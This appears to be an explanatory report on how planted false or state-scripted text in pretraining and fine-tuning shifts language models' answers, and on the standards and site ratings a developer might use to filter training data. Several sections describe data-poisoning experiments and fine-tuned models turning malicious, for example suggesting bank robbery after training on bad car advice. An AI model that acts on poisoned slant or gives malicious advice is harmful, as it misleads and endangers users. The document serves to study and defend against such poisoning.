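Slanted text can shift a model's answers even if it contains no false statements. Waight and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its original training data. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample from CulturaX. Each copy then went through ordinary post-training in English.

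After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model to nearly 80% of 144 Chinese-language questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the study, explains that 50% would mean no difference. The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far, but some shifted a long way. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

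Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. Unscripted state news is a more useful comparison because it covered the same events as the scripted articles but had a weaker effect. The government's wording therefore seems to matter beyond the choice of subject. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

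The researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English to see whether they show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time, while the figure for questions that were not about China was about 50%. Questions taken from real users showed the same pattern, and when the team repeated the audit on newer models, every one still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese.

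Waight and colleagues then extended the audit to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press is less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may write more favorably about its government for reasons other than state control. Post-training may also work differently across languages. The Llama experiment makes the training-data explanation plausible, but it can't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media.

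### How false text affects decisions and stories

In most of these experiments, researchers ask a model about the planted claim itself. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the claim affects decisions that depend on it. In their guessing game, which never appears in training, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers.

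Eight models, each trained on 1,000 false statements per capital, preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average when tested directly. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true statements. So a model can repeat a false claim almost every time and still rarely act on it. False statements also changed the smallest model's picks in some cases where it still preferred the true capital when tested directly. At a dose of 500 statements, it preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, and those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the pick changed from the right city to the false one.

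Tian and Rizoiu mixed 100 passages based on the false bushfire posts from the first section into other training text, where they made up 1.76% of the total. They asked the trained model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers included the assertion that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that never mentioned arson. The count ranged from two to eight of 12 answers across training runs, so the exact rate is uncertain.

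The models' output often omitted the number 183 but still included the claim about arrests. It still included that claim when the researchers corrected the number in the training posts to 24 but left the misleading wording about arrests. Correcting the figure in a post would therefore not remove the false story.

### Bad medical advice in fine-tuning

Training on wrong medical advice can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they briefly trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 questions with answers. Versions trained on incorrect health advice gave malicious or unethical answers to questions that had nothing to do with health. Training on correct health advice did not have this effect, but training on wrong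 advice in other fields did. A version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Subtle errors in the training advice led to slightly more bad behavior than cartoonish ones, and subtle errors are also harder for a filter to find. Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice in different proportions. Mild effects appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. At 5%, the model still passed the behavior test, but an internal signal that normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters had already grown stronger. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones likely to give it.

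*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that other researchers have reproduced the effect across several model families. The size of the effect is less certain. *Position* (2026), a critique of such research, reports a test of models fine-tuned on harmless data about either aesthetic preferences or toilet humor. Even so, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned under a common scoring method. Low single-digit rates may therefore reflect fine-tuning in general or a scoring method that labels answers misaligned too readily. This is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, who used a stricter test and compared bad advice with good advice in the same format.

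All of this happened after pretraining, when the model had already learned to act as an assistant, and the examples showed that assistant giving bad advice thousands of times. A web page promoting magnet therapy, among trillions of tokens of other text, doesn't show the assistant giving advice. The result is a strong reason to check medical examples used in post-training, but much weaker evidence that health myths on the web will make a model malicious.

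### Whether size or later training protects a model

The table compares the experiments. The third column shows what the added text had to compete with, which often explains the results better than the dose does.

| Work | When the text went in | Competing text | Dose with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | Accurate medical text in the corpus | 0.001% of tokens |
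| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Probably little on the chosen brands | 0.001% of tokens |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Practically none | 250 documents |
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | True versions of the same facts | Small at 10% of the text, large at 50% |
| Waight and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Little Chinese text in the original model | 6,400 documents |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | The model's earlier knowledge | 100 passages for the bushfire story |
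| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Correct answers in the same set | 25% of 6,000 examples |

Making a model larger does little on its own to protect it from false text. In Graf and colleagues' base models, the effect of the highest dose stayed between 18.6 and 20.7 points at every size. *Layer of Truth* found the highest rate of false answers, about 64%, in its largest model. In Waight and colleagues' audit, the larger of two Claude models gave the more pro-government answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller one. Krestnikov also ran the mathematics test on models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the wrong answers followed a pattern that the model could learn, the right solution's share of the probability fell from about 5 points above the level expected from copying frequencies to about 7 below it. The guessing game is a partial exception, because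 within one family of models the smallest was by far the easiest to mislead. The controlled experiments also used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

Post-training helps more. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, it cut a shift of 11 to 19 points to between 2 and 3, even though the new examples were general chat and safety dialogues. The planted text in those runs looked like a chat transcript. When they planted plain prose instead, which is closer to an ordinary web page, the effect nearly disappeared at the two largest model sizes (0.1 and −0.3 points). Waight and colleagues' models kept their slant after post-training, but they had been trained on the slanted text just before it, and the post-training was in English while the questions were in Chinese. A developer who tests only in English could easily miss any remaining slant.

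Correction also works better on general behavior than on the particular fault. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and the malicious answers almost vanished. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Similarly, general post-training may make a model more careful overall but leave a specific myth about fluoride in place.

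Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize checking data used near the end of training. For Olmo 3, that would mean starting with the post-training examples and the selected material used just before them, which are far easier to check than the main corpus.

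## Deciding which claims count as verified

The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose false text to plant, so they already knew it was false. A developer who filters web text needs a standard for deciding which claims count as verified, and for health claims there are six main candidates.

| Standard | What it settles | What it leaves undecided | Speed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
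| Health agency statements | What officials currently advise | Questions the agency has not addressed, and often how strong the evidence is | Overnight to several years | Governments |
| Systematic reviews | What all the studies of one question add up to | Questions that few people have studied | A year or more, with irregular updates | The reviewers and their publisher |
| Graded evidence | How far to trust the evidence on one outcome | Whether a treatment is worth its costs and risks | As slow as the review behind it | The reviewers who assign the grades |
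| Peer review | Whether a study was fit to publish | Whether its finding is true | Months, but retraction can take over a decade | Journal editors and referees |
| Fact-checkers | Specific claims that are spreading | Claims that no fact-checker has picked up | Days | Editors and funders |
| Expert panels | What to do when evidence is incomplete | Questions on which the panel itself splits | Months to years | Whoever appoints the members |

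A developer can also rate whole websites, but whoever does the rating still needs a standard of this kind.

### Health agencies

Agency statements are the easiest standard to apply, because they are short and public and cover many of the questions people ask. But agencies write them to guide behavior, and sometimes word them more firmly than the evidence allows. On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It held that the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, not in fine particles that hang in the air. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health bodies to recognize airborne spread, and within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public guidance began describing infection by lingering particles in April 2021 and used the word "airborne"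 that December. A filter that followed the WHO in the spring of 2020 would have deleted pages that correctly said the virus was airborne.

The WHO moved slowly toward the evidence, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its verdict on vaccines and autism when the evidence had not changed. Its website used to say that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism", as Good Morning America reported. On November 19, 2025, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the agency replaced that page. The new text of *Autism and Vaccines* calls "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. A spokesman for Kennedy's department told Axios (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science" but did not answer questions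 about its timing or who was involved.

The revised CDC page cites little new research. Its timeline of official reviews of DTaP, the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, ends with a 2021 update that identified no new studies. The main recent work it discusses is a Danish study from July 2025 of more than 1.2 million children, which found no association between the aluminum in vaccines and autism. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (FactCheck.org, 2025) showed that the CDC had picked out two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables to suggest a risk. The study's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would look significant by chance even if aluminum had no effect.

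The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the CDC had kept the heading under an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician whose vote Kennedy had needed for confirmation. In July 2026, the agency replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". It did this to win Cassidy's support for its nominee for director, and changed nothing else, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). The November wording was still there in September 2026. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported in August that the secretary's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

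Before the change, a filter that follows the CDC would have removed pages claiming that vaccines cause autism. Afterwards, it would treat that claim as undecided. If it removes unsupported claims as well as false ones, it would also start deleting pages by pediatricians who write that vaccines do not cause autism.

Following "the official source" also requires choosing one. In December 2025, a WHO expert committee reaffirmed that there is no link between vaccines and autism. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, found that many American pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for information, and that some write their own. If a developer counts a claim as contested whenever official bodies disagree, one government can cause a settled claim to be counted as contested by editing a web page. A safer rule is to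 count a claim as contested only when the disagreement rests on evidence.

### Expert panels, peer review and fact-checkers

Expert panels can give people advice before the evidence is complete, but they sometimes guess wrong. In 2000, a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. It had little evidence for this, and the academy withdrew the advice in 2008. In the LEAP trial, published in 2015, researchers randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut regularly or avoid it. By age five, about 17% of the avoidance group were allergic to peanut, compared with about 3% of the group assigned to eat it. In 2017, a US government-sponsored panel advised that the infants at highest risk start eating peanut at four to six months. For years, a filter built on the 2000 advice would have treated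 the practice now recommended as dangerous misinformation.

A panel's verdicts also depend on who appoints its members. In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose replacements. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* that his department rewrote the charters of two federal advisory committees in July 2026 in ways that went "well beyond routine renewal". A developer who adopts a panel as a standard would need to record who sat on it when it reached each verdict.

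Peer review is a much weaker standard than its reputation suggests. Referees judge whether a study is fit to publish, usually without access to everything the researchers did, and two peer-reviewed papers can reach opposite conclusions. A 2010 paper reported that boys who had received the hepatitis B vaccine were more likely to have an autism diagnosis. Its publisher did not retract it until May 2026, after an independent statistician found "fundamental methodological flaws". Two months later, NOTUS reported in *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* that the CDC had not removed its reference to the paper. A filter that accepted claims from peer-reviewed papers would have kept this one for 16 years, and would still keep it if it also accepted claims from the CDC.

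Fact-checkers are faster, and those outside government can contradict it, as FactCheck.org did. But they mostly check claims that are already popular, and their verdicts depend on the experts they consult. In September 2020, the American site PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the coronavirus was made in a laboratory. It based the rating on the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and withdrew the rating in May 2021 because more scientists had come to dispute that assertion.

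A correct fact-check can also go out of date. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, once examined a claim that the CDC had "capitulated" to an activist group by dropping its statement that vaccines do not cause autism. It found, correctly at the time, that the agency had not changed its position. If a developer stored that verdict without a date, a filter using it would now delete accurate news reports that the CDC changed its position in November 2025.

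### Systematic reviews and the GRADE levels

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question using a method set out in advance, judge the quality of each, and combine the results where they can. The best-known publisher of such reviews in medicine is Cochrane, an international organization. Its reviewers rate the evidence on each main outcome with a system called GRADE, which has four levels:

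| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what people did, usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the level if the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, involve too few people, or measured something other than what the reviewers are asking about. They also lower it if unfavorable results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, which is how observational evidence that smoking causes lung cancer can rate well.

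A GRADE level indicates how certain the evidence is, whether it supports a claim or contradicts it. High-certainty evidence may show that a treatment does nothing, so a developer who kept only claims with "high-grade evidence" could keep the claim that a useless drug works. A filter should therefore check both the GRADE level and whether the evidence supports the claim.

Applying the preference for trials too rigidly can also make a settled question look open. The CDC page acknowledges that reviewers found no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with a high strength of evidence, but discounts this finding as "observational evidence only". FactCheck.org explains that a trial would be unethical because it would mean withholding a vaccine known to work from half the children.

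Reviewers also change their minds fairly often. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 Cochrane review summaries published since 2000 and had a small OpenAI model turn each into a question with a verdict. Reviewers had looked at 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed on 512 of them, or a third. In 2011, for example, reviewers wrote that they needed better trials to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. The share is probably lower across all medical questions, since reviewers have more reason to return to a question when new studies appear.

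### "No evidence for" and "evidence against"

The most common change among those 512 questions was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict. These changes did not overturn an earlier firm verdict, and a filter has to treat claims that lack enough information differently from claims that have a firm verdict.

Suppose two studies test whether a supplement causes heart attacks, and both find the same rate among people who take it and people who don't (a risk ratio of 1.0). The first study has 200 participants and a margin of error from 0.4 to 2.5, so the supplement might halve the risk or double it. The second has a million participants and a margin from 0.97 to 1.03. Both teams could write that they "found no evidence of harm", but only the second has evidence against any sizable harm, and even it cannot exclude a 1% increase in risk.

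No study can rule out every possible effect, so if a claim counts as undecided until someone has ruled it out, no claim that something has an effect can ever be labeled false. The CDC page uses this standard for vaccines. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compared it in comments to FactCheck.org to saying "you haven't proven that ghosts don't exist".

The CDC does have a narrower point, which is that there is a gap in the direct research on DTaP and autism. In 2012, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. But researchers have tested the proposed mechanisms, including aluminum, a mercury-based preservative and the number of vaccines given, and have repeatedly found no association. Reviewers will therefore label the claim that DTaP causes autism undecided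 if they count only direct studies, and false if they also weigh the indirect evidence.

Most health questions that people ask a chatbot are less settled than this. *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, November 2026) describes a random sample of Cochrane reviews that covered 1,567 treatments and other interventions. About one in ten interventions had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome, 30% had moderate-certainty evidence, 34% low and 24% very low. Ben McNeil, who founded the health-information service Metafact, gives examples of everyday questions, including whether magnesium helps people sleep and whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics. Such questions tend to remain unsettled because good trials are expensive, and few people have a reason to pay for a large one on a cheap supplement.

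A filter that accepted only high-certainty claims would remove nine-tenths of those interventions, and one that also accepted moderate-certainty claims would still remove about six-tenths. The model would then have very little information about the treatments people ask about most. A better filter would compare a claim's wording with the strength of its evidence. "Magnesium cures insomnia" overstates weak evidence, while "small trials suggest that magnesium may help some people sleep" might describe it fairly. In *Meeting the challenge of health misinformation together*, Angela McLean and Chris Whitty, two senior British scientific advisers, write that health AI tools should similarly indicate how certain their answers are, ideally in numbers. A model is more likely to learn to do this if its corpus still contains cautious writing about uncertain treatments.

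### Whether models hold on to superseded medicine

Vladika and colleagues also tested eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 on the 512 changed questions. Each model had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" from memory. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, which *Facts Fade Fast* describes as a consistent reliance on outdated knowledge.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With three possible answers, random guessing would give the outdated one about 33% of the time, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time. The models did almost as badly when scored against the newest verdicts. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new verdicts better than the old ones, and Mistral matched both about equally well. The test mainly shows that these models could not reliably reproduce Cochrane's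 conclusions from either before or after the change.

The same study has better evidence about the corpus, because OLMo 2's training data is public and the researchers could count how often each review's title appears in Dolma. The counts fall almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, because websites have had more time to quote the older ones. If models learn findings roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, as earlier experiments suggest, new findings start at a disadvantage. A truth filter does not fix this unless it includes the date each verdict changed, since an old review is an accurate account of what reviewers concluded at the time.

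### Political claims

Political claims have no equivalent of Cochrane, and evidence could not settle many of them. Some can be checked, such as the claim that fewer than one in ten estates in Britain pays inheritance tax, which official statistics confirm. A developer can use those statistics much like a health agency's statements, though a government may interfere with either.

"Abolishing it will create 100,000 jobs" is a prediction, so nobody can verify it when it is made. Even years later, an economist would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been otherwise. Forecasts by respected institutions are useful evidence, but a filter that removed every prediction contradicting them would also remove the ones that turned out to be right.

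Calling the estate tax a "death tax" is a framing, a choice of words and emphasis that makes one view of the subject feel natural. A framing can mislead without containing a false statement. A model still learned the arson story from Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire posts after the researchers had corrected the number in them. Anyone filtering framings has to decide which emphasis is fair, and that usually depends on politics.

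Finally, "parents have a right to pass on everything they earned" is a value judgment, and no standard in the table above applies to it. A truth filter for political text can therefore defensibly judge only the first kind of claim. Political writers mix all four kinds, often in one paragraph, so the filter needs to judge individual statements instead of whole articles.

### Six claims under three standards

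The table below applies three of the standards to six claims as of September 2026. The agency is the WHO for 5G and the CDC for vaccines. "Undecided" means someone examined the claim and could not settle it, and "no verdict" means nobody has ruled on it. The last row assumes that neither the agency nor the fact-checkers have addressed the antibiotics claim, as is common for questions that interest only doctors and patients.

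| Claim | Health agency | Systematic reviews | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The MMR vaccine prevents measles | True | True | True |
| 2. 5G networks cause COVID-19 | False | No verdict | False |
| 3. The MMR vaccine causes autism | Undecided | False | False |
| 4. The DTaP vaccine causes autism | Undecided | Undecided | False |
| 5. Vaccines do not cause autism | Undecided | Undecided | True |
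| 6. Long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary infections in children | No verdict | True | No verdict |

The standards give the same verdict on claims 1 and 2 and different verdicts on claims 3, 4 and 5. Claim 6 has only one verdict. The verdicts differ because the standards require different amounts of evidence before a question counts as settled. No claim is true under one standard and false under another.

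If the table used the CDC's wording from before November 19, 2025, the agency column would read "false" for claims 3 and 4 and "true" for claim 5. The agency and the fact-checkers would then agree on every claim that both had ruled on, and the number of disputed claims would fall from three to two. The other columns would stay the same.

A single label per claim hides all this, so a developer would do better to store each verdict with its source, the strength of the evidence and a date:

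| Claim | Source | Verdict | Strength of evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | US government evidence review | False | High | 2014 |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | CDC page, old version | False | Not graded | Until November 19, 2025 |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | CDC page, new version | Undecided | Disputes the earlier grade, cites no new review | From November 19, 2025; last checked September 2026 |
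| Long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary infections in children | Cochrane | Undecided | Better trials needed | 2011 |
| Long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary infections in children | Cochrane | True | Weak ("may reduce") | 2019 |

The record shows whether the evidence changed along with a verdict. It did for antibiotics, but the CDC's verdict on the MMR vaccine changed without any change in the evidence. A developer could require a person to investigate any case like the CDC's before the filter acts on it. The dates also let a filter compare a page with what reviewers knew when the page was written, so that a 2011 article on antibiotics counts as outdated rather than false.

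Keeping such a record is a lot of work, and the verdicts may contain mistakes. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 of the automatically produced labels in *Facts Fade Fast* and found 92% correct. A common error was confusing "refuted" with "not enough information", which is the most important distinction for a truth filter.

### Removing only what every standard rejects

One cautious policy is to remove a claim only if it has been checked against at least two standards and judged false under all of them. A true claim would then be kept unless several standards were wrong about it. If three standards each rejected 5% of true claims and their errors were independent, all three would reject the same true claim only once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

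In practice, the sources' mistakes are not independent. If the fact-checkers repeat the agency, there are only two independent opinions, and the figure rises to one in 400. In March 2020, a fact-checker who asked the WHO whether COVID-19 was airborne would have added a second "false" verdict but no new evidence. So the rule protects true claims only if at least two of the sources have examined the evidence themselves.

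The policy also leaves many false claims in the corpus. If each standard rejects 80% of false claims, again independently, all three will reject only about 51% of them. In the six-claim example, the policy would remove only claim 2, about 5G. Before November 2025, it would also have removed claim 3, that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but the CDC's new wording prevents its removal.

Nearly half of the Dolma documents that support the 12 health claims in *Diagnosing our datasets* blame vaccines for autism. A rule that removes a claim only when every standard rejects it keeps all of these documents, because the CDC changed its page. The developer can remove them again by dropping the CDC or by using the WHO for vaccines as well. There are good reasons to do that, but the developer is then choosing which authority to believe and should be able to explain why.

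## Filtering by source

The least demanding way to filter a corpus is to judge whole sites rather than individual pages. A developer takes a list of scored web domains, such as reuters.com, and drops every page from domains that score below a cut-off. Looking up a domain takes almost no computing power, and the developer doesn't have to check individual claims. The method assumes that a publisher's standards vary little from page to page.

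### How raters score a site

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores each one from 0 to 100 using nine criteria. These include whether the site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Some criteria concern transparency, such as whether the site says who owns it, so a site can lose points without having published anything false. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website, rates factual reporting and political bias separately. Ad Fontes Media rates outlets by having at least three analysts, with left, right and center views, read individual articles from each one.

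*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of ratings, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the scores. A dash marks a rating that NewsGuard does not allow researchers to publish.

| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Eight fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
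| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Researchers usually treat a NewsGuard score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable, following the company's former advice. The same cut-off gives different results on other scales. At the equivalent cut-off of 0.60, Fox News fails on NewsGuard's scale but passes on Ad Fontes's, and the Chicago Tribune fails on the fact-checkers' scale. Scores fall below 0.60 for 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the fact-checkers were given many more bad sites to rate. A developer therefore needs a separate cut-off for each list. *Current engagement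 with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for example, uses 60 for NewsGuard but 7 for MBFC's ten-point scale, on which a higher number is worse.

The raters agree much more on which sites are better than others. Correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that agreement arises because the sets, like the health standards in the previous section, are not fully independent. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, consists of sites that MBFC had already rated as having low credibility, and another combines lists from several media and fact-checking organizations.

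Lin and colleagues also merged the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 domains. Since no rater covers them all, they first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones with a statistical model. They then calculated the single weighted combination that best captures how the ratings vary together, which accounts for 68% of the variation. The result covers far more sites than any one rater, but much of it is based on estimates. Ad Fontes contributed only 283 real ratings and the fact-checkers 60. They also produced several versions of the estimates and kept the one in which the raters agreed most, which probably makes the estimated ratings look more consistent than real ones would be.

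Even with this shared score, researchers use different cutoffs for reliability. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, call a site reliable above 0.66, unreliable below 0.33, and "questionable" in between. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, divide high from low reliability at 0.7, so a site that scores 0.68 is reliable in the first study but has low reliability in the second.

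*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) provides a free list of 2,672 problem domains, compiled from the Iffy index and an older list, OpenSources. Each domain gets a base score for its category, from 0 for "fake" through 0.5 for "mixed" to 1 for "reliable", and this makes up at least half of the final score. Smaller adjustments lower the score of sites that fact-checkers have often reviewed and raise it for popular or long-established ones. The bonus for age is odd, because the listed sites have a median age of 14 years.

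On this list, a cut-off of 0.4 removes about 1,330 sites and a cut-off of 0.6 removes about 2,660, because half of the list is in the "mixed" category. Some sites are in that category because OpenSources labeled them "political" or "bias", which is not evidence that their claims are false. A developer who chose the higher cut-off to catch more falsehoods would also remove sites for their opinions.

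### Language models as raters

Human raters are slow, so a developer might use a language model to score the millions of sites that raters haven't reached. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the addresses of 7,523 sites and asked for a score from 0 to 1, or −1 for unfamiliar sites. The models' scores correlated strongly with one another (0.79 on average) but only moderately with the combined expert score (0.50). The latter figure is in the lower half of the range of correlations between human rating sets.

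The models were least useful for little-known sites, where a developer would need them most. The larger models often declined to rate these sites, and only 41% of the list received a score from all nine models. The smaller models answered more often but made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. The problem is probably worse outside English-language news. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam found the same pattern of refusals and made-up answers even for that country's 20 most popular outlets.

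Showing the model some of the site's text helps only modestly. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but Llama 4 Maverick also labeled 35% of the reliable sites unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. When the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only the address, its F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's barely changed. The models seem to rely heavily on what they already associate with a site's name, which can't help with a site that few people have written about. Yang and Menczer point out that this reliance also gives anyone who wants a good rating a reason to fill the web with flattering reviews of their own site.

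Both studies found a political lean in the models' errors. Seven of the nine models Yang and Menczer tested favored left-leaning sites relative to the experts' ratings, and the reliable sites that models wrongly rejected in Loru and colleagues' study were more often right-leaning. In Yang and Menczer's tests, telling a model to answer as a political independent brought its ratings somewhat closer to the experts'.

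It is unclear whether ordinary readers could replace expert raters. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of Loru, Nudo and colleagues' study, non-experts who judged sites by a set procedure showed little or no agreement with NewsGuard. But Yang and Menczer cite an experiment in which the averaged ratings of people from both political sides tracked expert ratings well.

Language models can partly identify reliable sources but mostly don't use this ability unless prompted, according to a test of 13 models by Ashkinaze and colleagues. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and measured how far its answer moved. The size of the move had a correlation of just 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the models were asked to rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with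 expert scores, and they then gave more weight to sites they had rated highly. The test covers text that a model reads in a conversation, and a model in pretraining may treat sources differently, but the results give no reason to expect that models will discount weak sources in training data without a separate rating step.

The newest model in these tests was GPT-5, and current models may do better. But in Ashkinaze and colleagues' matched pairs, larger and newer models were no better at favoring reliable sites, although they were better at identifying claims that would improve their answers.

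### False text on good sites and true text on bad ones

Almost any list of approved sources would include scientific journals, which would also let in the papers those journals have retracted. The hepatitis B study from the previous section remained published for 16 years before its publisher withdrew it. A retraction notice usually has little effect on copies of the paper, or of news stories about it, that are already on the web.

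Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models can identify such retractions. He took 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of online attention, all withdrawn at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave three downloadable models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Gemma 3 missed 84% and DeepSeek R1 missed 88%. Models would presumably miss a larger share of retractions among less famous papers. False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of answers on a large set of papers that had not been retracted.

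All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers, when chance would have produced less than one such match, so they had learned something about retractions. But their explanations were usually wrong in the details, and they often justified a "no" by saying that the abstract did not mention a retraction. They may have relied on the abstract instead of their training, in which case the test understates what they learned. The test also does not measure how often models repeat retracted findings, although an earlier study by Thelwall and others suggested that models may never consider a paper's retraction when answering questions about its subject.

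Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had also been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". When given the full text, the models recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases. A developer could match the corpus against a public list of retracted papers and either remove them or label every copy "RETRACTED". This is still filtering by source, but applied to individual papers instead of journals.

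Source filters also commonly make the opposite error and delete good articles. Lin and colleagues note that poor sites often reprint articles from better ones, such as the Associated Press. Deleting those copies loses nothing if the original is in the corpus. But if the developer removes duplicates first and happens to keep the poor site's copy, a later source filter will delete the only one left. Developers can avoid this by blocking sites before removing duplicates, as the Olmo 3 pipeline does with its lists of spam and pornography sites.

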